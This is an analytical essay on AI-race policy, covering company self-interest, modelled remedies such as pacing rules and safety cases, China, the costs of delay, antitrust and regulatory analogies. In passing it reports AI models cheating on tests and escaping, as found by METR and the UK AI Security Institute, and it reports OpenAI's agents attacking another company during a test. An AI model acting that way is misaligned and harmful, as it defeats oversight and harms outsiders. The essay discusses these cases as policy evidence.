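| Transparency laws such as California's SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million, including Anthropic |
| Independent testing before release | Every developer it covers, with small ones paying the largest share of their revenue |
| Limits on selling advanced chips to China | Chinese developers, and the chipmakers that lose sales |
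| One federal law in place of state laws | Users in states with stricter rules, if the federal law is weaker |
| An industry-wide limit on the pace of development | All frontier developers, though a company that is behind also loses its chance to catch up |

Of the policies Amodei supports, chip limits best fit the charge of self-interest. He argues for them on national security grounds, and he may be right, but they would cost Anthropic almost nothing and would hold back the companies that undercut its prices. SB 53, which he backs along with New York's RAISE Act, fits the charge least, because most of its duties fall on the developers that can afford them and small rivals are largely exempt.

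Whether a testing requirement favors large developers depends on which companies it covers. A review costing $10 million would take 0.02% of OpenAI's annual sales but 10% of the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million. Exempting the smaller company would remove OpenAI's advantage, but the requirement would then offer no protection if that company built a dangerous model. The exemptions a developer's lobbyists ask for are therefore evidence of whether it is seeking an advantage.

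Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, describes how the largest AI companies could gain from talking about safety even if no rules follow. If they look like the safest bet, investors and chip suppliers may favour them over smaller competitors. "They're creating a wall or a moat," he says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026). This is plausible, but investors had many other reasons to prefer companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

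### What a warning costs

The companies' warnings have done them some harm. California is using OpenAI's admissions in court to argue that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, and a company that publicly describes a danger will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know. Concern about what Anthropic's Mythos and Fable could do also helped prompt a government order restricting them in June. The companies point to their conduct as well as their words. Anthropic's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI's said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

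Companies have been rewarded too. Amodei says that Anthropic's safety practices attract recruits. The company's warnings to investors didn't prevent a record debut when it first sold shares to the public in November, two months after his essay. On balance, the general warnings seem to have done companies little harm, while disclosures of specific failures and delays to training have done more, so the latter deserve more weight.

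An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous. Its maker would issue a warning 90% of the time if it were dangerous, and 80% of the time if it were safe, because warnings bring in investors. A warning should then raise the reader's estimate only to 53%. If false warnings were expensive, so that the company would issue one only 20% of the time when the technology was safe, a warning should raise the estimate to 82%.

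Self-interest therefore makes a warning less informative, but it gives no reason to think the danger is smaller than it seemed before the warning. The reader in the first case is still at 53%. If critics show that Anthropic profits from sounding worried, they have shown that its worry is poor evidence, but they would need another argument to show that AI is safe. A company's assurances that its product is harmless are also less informative for this reason, since they usually help sales even more than warnings do.

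Better evidence has to come from people with less to gain. In the 2023 survey, academics and industry researchers both gave a median of at least 5% for outcomes like extinction, so a wish to sell AI models can't fully explain their estimates. Yoshua Bengio, who has no frontier model to sell, has put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. These are still opinions, and the findings of METR and the UK's AI Security Institute on cheating and escapes are more useful because they describe what models did. But METR depends on companies for access. Outsiders also still can't properly check how fast AI is speeding up its own development, which was Amodei's other reason for slowing down, because of Anthropic's redactions.

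## Would binding rules or a slower pace reduce the danger?

Someone can agree that competition makes AI more dangerous and still reject the proposed remedies. A rule might hold back careful developers but not reckless ones, or delay medical advances for years to avoid a small risk.

Five remedies get most of the attention. A single developer could hold back. Auditors could check every developer's safety work without limiting how fast developers move. Governments could require every developer to spend a fixed share of its computing power on safety research, or to have a safety case approved before each major step. A common rule could also limit the pace of the whole industry.

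### Five remedies in one model

Gan's model of three racing developers allows a rough comparison, though it leaves out foreign rivals. In the main case, racing at full speed brings a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan repeats part of the analysis with that chance set at 25%.

| Remedy | Chance of catastrophe, main case | Chance in the 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% |
| One developer holds back | 57% | not reported |
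| Audits, if they make safety research 25% more productive | 66% | not reported |
| Every developer spends 25% of its computing power on safety | 53.6% | not reported |
| Approved safety cases (an assumption, not a result) | 40% | 10% |
| Common rule on pace, with at most a year's delay | 47% | not reported |
| Common rule on pace | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Common rule on pace, plus the 25% safety share | 4.1% | not reported |

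If one developer alone cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 0.06%, the share that the common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls by about a quarter as much as it would if the limit bound all three. If the prize were smaller relative to developers' other potential gains, a small cut by one developer would instead make the others speed up.

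Gan does not model how audits work. In the model, the White House accord has no effect on the race because it leaves each developer's gain from speeding up unchanged. Audits could still improve safety research. If they made it 25% more productive and developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But developers would respond to the lower danger by speeding up, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

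The same thing happens when every developer has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. Capability research rises from 50% of computing power to 75%, which leaves none for customers. If developers had kept it at 50%, Gan's other results imply a chance of about 46%, rather than the reported 53.6%. No real company could stop serving its customers, so the model probably understates what a safety requirement would achieve.

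The larger safety share lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points when developers are free to race, but by less than two under a common rule. At least in this model, a government that could control the pace would therefore gain little from also dictating safety budgets.

Gan argues that the race would also slow if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Each developer's research would then advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, developers would keep some findings secret or release them late. Publication would also help foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse the technology.

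### What drives these numbers

Delay helps only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Otherwise, slowing down would only mean more months of exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development.

The safety share has only a modest effect because the model also assumes that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that quadrupling safety computing power only doubles the other half. Five times as much safety computing power therefore speeds up learning by just 62%. If safety research scales better than that, a required share would be much more effective.

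With a full-speed chance of 25%, the common rule still removes most of the danger, though the danger is smaller to begin with. Gan's formula gives a takeoff of about 48 months, 30 months longer than the race, compared with 51 months longer in the main case. On the table's figures, each month of delay reduces the danger by about half as much as in the main case. A developer that races also needs a smaller push to join the common rule. Before accepting a month's delay, it requires a reduction in danger 6.9 times as large as the rule requires, down from 33 times.

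The 47% figure may matter most for policy. A shared rule that can delay AI by only a year still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 points, but lowering it to single digits requires a delay of several years.

### Stopping alone

Some people think it can be rational for one developer to hold back, even though this looks weak in the table. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who argued in August 2026 that nobody should be doing capability research at a frontier developer. Irving thinks the situation is too dangerous to be a prisoner's dilemma, and that one person or company stopping makes it easier for others to stop. He prefers industry agreements, laws and treaties, but says they might take years. He accepts that his argument fails if the danger is low. Mowshowitz didn't think the danger had reached that point, but was much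 less confident of this than two weeks earlier.

Gan's formulas partly support Irving. A developer that alone cut its research share to the level in the common rule would almost certainly lose the prize, and its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth. But the chance of catastrophe would fall by 18 percentage points. If the developer counted the harm to everyone else as a loss equal to even a third of what it hoped to earn, it would do better to hold back than to race at full speed.

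Distrust of rivals would raise that threshold, as it did in the two-developer example. Gan's model also includes no peer pressure of the kind Irving hopes for, so it can't show whether one company's example would persuade the others.

### Rules a government could impose

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the United States, which the group calls tentative.

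The simplest rule is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses internally. The government could enforce it by making developers use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Developers could still stockpile training data for later and make existing models cheaper to run.

Rules could also reserve computing power, perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so developers would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would then be funding work its rivals could use. But researchers may avoid experiments on the company's best methods if publishing the results would reveal them.

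The government could instead limit which models do AI research, for instance by allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a new model before the developer could use it to build the next one. The rule would have little downside if AI research isn't about to accelerate, so people who doubt that it will could also support it. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

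AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be the best system if it were done well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would examine each company's safety case and estimate the chance that its work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The company would have to keep that chance below a set level, such as 1% a month. Unlike a limit on computing power, this would reward a developer for withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer but less efficient design.

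One per cent a month is a very high risk. US aviation rules allow about a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic aircraft failure per flight hour. AI Futures Project chose the 1% limit because it thought a stricter one might be unachievable during a takeoff, and its example still ends with a 40% chance of catastrophe.

The estimates would also be judgements, so companies could lobby to change them and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A rule about computing power is cruder but easier to apply equally. Its main technical weakness is that most of the delay it creates comes while models are still fairly weak, when extra time is less useful.

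The group is confident that strong limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate coding, but its members disagree about whether to impose them now.

### Would China win?

American officials most often object that a slowdown would help China. President Trump said in July 2025 that the United States would win the AI race. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June 2026 David Sacks put the US lead over China at only six to nine months.

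The developers who want to slow down share much of this concern. Anthropic argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that democracies must lead in AI, and that their advantage in computing power comes partly from US limits on chip exports. Amodei assumes in his case for pacing that these limits stay in place.

The objection that regulation would make America lose the AI race with China is much weaker against modest rules than against a long delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that a model's quality depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, and America is well ahead in computing power. Audits or spending a small share of resources on safety would reduce that lead only slightly, but a halt of several years could eliminate it.

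AI Futures Project estimates that American AI developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in capability. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and adopting American methods. Slowing American development would therefore slow China too. American companies' security is also too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models, so if a developer races ahead, China may steal its best model. Time spent improving security could lengthen the American lead.

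These arguments are reasonable, but the one-year estimate is a judgement, and having only about a year limits what the United States can achieve alone. With that much time, the chance of catastrophe in the main case would still be 40% or more under either Gan's common rule or the AI Futures Project's safety cases. Most of the reduction in risk attributed to a common rule would require China's cooperation.

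China might cooperate, since its leaders would also lose from a catastrophe. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomes steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline falls far short of an agreed limit, and the United States would have to decide what to do if China refused a limit. AI Futures Project proposes slowing down anyway and speeding up again if China is about to overtake.

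### What a delay would cost

A slower pace could also mean that people die whom AI would have saved. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still concludes that developers must slow down, because an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Delaying better AI by a year would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This holds even if better AI would prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur each year, which amount to about 0.8% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Gan's one-year delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, though not every catastrophe would kill everyone. But someone who puts the total chance of extinction at 0.1%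 would conclude that no safety rule could justify a year's delay on those terms.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies the same trade-off with more realistic benefits. He considers an AI that raises living standards by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and asks how long people should keep it running. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise incomes about 55-fold but carry a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra income fades faster (a "risk aversion" of 2 in the standard formula, instead of 1), they should stop after four or five years, when the cumulative risk is about 4%, because people who are already comfortable have little to gain from more income and a lot to lose.

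Jones finds that even cautious people would accept a much larger risk if AI also greatly reduced deaths from disease, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does. This makes medicine the best argument against delay, much better than economic growth.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a new technology that might cause a disaster. Society learns more about the risk over time, but businesses that have adopted the technology can't easily go back, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can justify slower adoption, because society has more to lose by finding out too late.

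Neither model includes a foreign rival. Jones also assumes that people can stop using AI whenever they choose, which rules out the possibility that they lose control of it.

A slower pace needn't mean fewer benefits in the short term. Hospitals and laboratories could use more of today's AI if developers had to spend 70% of their computing power on customers. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes limiting only the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and moving the resources into applications and safety. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, made much the same point in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. Ball has in mind a temporary slowdown, during which progress would still be much faster than it is today.

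### Who would gain power from the rules?

Safety rules could protect large companies from competition. Vance warned in Paris that when a big incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

The race models complicate this objection because they find that fewer competitors mean a slower race. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% with three developers to 53% with two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation can leave society better off in some circumstances. A rule that drives out small developers might therefore reduce the danger of an accident while giving one or two companies enormous influence, an effect the models leave out.

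Officials could also abuse the rules. A government that can approve or block models can favour companies that please it, and the Trump administration's improvised order to Anthropic in June shows how little warning a company might get. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block a model only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse. It also proposes requiring safeguards against political favouritism. These limits are sensible, although "loss of control" is vague enough to cover a great deal.

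Amodei also concedes that "regulators often lack the information needed to make the right decisions", an argument he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek. This is why he preferred transparency laws in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law might have missed them while requiring pointless paperwork. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough to justify compulsory testing. Embedded evaluators would give officials much better information, but a regulator would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

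Sacks prefers product liability and market pressure to an approval process, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability avoids giving officials a veto, but it does little about a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to pay damages.

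### Making a slowdown legal and checkable

Sacks says the companies are free to slow down, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to agree not to. He also tells them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Without that exemption, it would be hard for them to make such an agreement.

US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a pause agreed between AI companies looks very much like such an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts condemn these agreements without considering the reasons for them. Even if a court did consider the reasons, safety might not count. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead adds that penalties, notifications and inspections would make a pause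 more reliable, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. A company that pauses alone runs little legal risk, which may partly explain why the companies have mostly acted separately.

A law requiring developers to stop at a stated threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, suggests a quicker route through the Defense Production Act. The government would supervise an industry agreement with a narrow antitrust exemption, covering shared safety practices, independent testing and coordinated delays. The word "cartel" is only partly fair, because this exemption would not let companies fix prices, though they would still be agreeing to delay products their customers want.

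Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). That may improve the chances of such a law, though Trump could veto it.

Any limit also needs inspectors who can catch a developer that secretly speeds up. AI Futures Project thinks that within one country, evaluators with access to company systems could do this, helped by interviews with whistleblowers and harsh penalties. Checking how a company uses its computers is easier than judging whether its model is safe.

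Checking another country is much harder, since a state could hide a data centre or tamper with the monitoring equipment. IFP wants the US government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre and test the methods before anyone needs them. It supports such preparations partly because little would be lost if the feared acceleration never comes. It found evidence that AI research is rapidly being automated, but much less evidence of how dangerous that would be. It also worries that without preparation, a frightened public would demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

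A limit on AI development can create danger later even if everyone obeys it. If chip production continues while developers hold back, computing power accumulates. AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement collapsed, everyone could put those chips to work and cause a very fast takeoff. A temporary slowdown therefore needs a plan for ending it.

### Aviation, nuclear power and medicines

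Amodei would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests and approves aircraft before airlines can fly them. Boeing and Airbus have competed fiercely under such rules for decades.

Competition can weaken binding rules. Boeing rushed the 737 MAX to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and the FAA left much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees. Regulators around the world grounded the model after two crashes within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Auditors whom AI companies choose and pay could fail in a similar way.

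Aircraft regulators can also learn from millions of flights and from past crashes, whereas an AI regulator would have no record of comparable catastrophes.

Nuclear power offers an example of companies policing each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because they realised that another accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. AI developers have a similar shared interest, but they have more to lose by sharing safety methods, because they sell to the same customers and a safety method can reveal how a model works. Most of the plant operators sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share safety improvements without losing customers.

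Nuclear power also shows that excessive caution can kill. When Germany closed reactors after the Fukushima accident, it burned more coal and gas. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A slowdown in AI could do comparable harm if it left people with worse medicine, although it wouldn't necessarily replace AI with something more dangerous, as coal and gas replaced nuclear power.

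Medicine comes closest to requiring permission for development itself. A company must notify the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The FDA reviews the evidence again before the company can sell the drug. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer hadn't shown it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed it. Kelsey could refuse approval without proving that thalidomide was dangerous, and a safety case for AI would likewise require the developer to show that its system is safe.

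Drug approval typically takes seven or eight years, according to Amodei, who thinks that system is too slow for the medicines AI may discover. But a frontier model is out of date within months. Patents protect a drug company from imitators while it waits for approval, whereas if one AI developer waits alone, a rival can release an equivalent model. A drug trial can hurt only the volunteers who take the drug, but an AI test can harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test.

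American regulators can make foreign manufacturers follow these rules by barring those that don't from selling in the United States. The same threat could work on a Chinese developer that wanted American customers, but it would not affect a model that the developer or the Chinese government used only in China.
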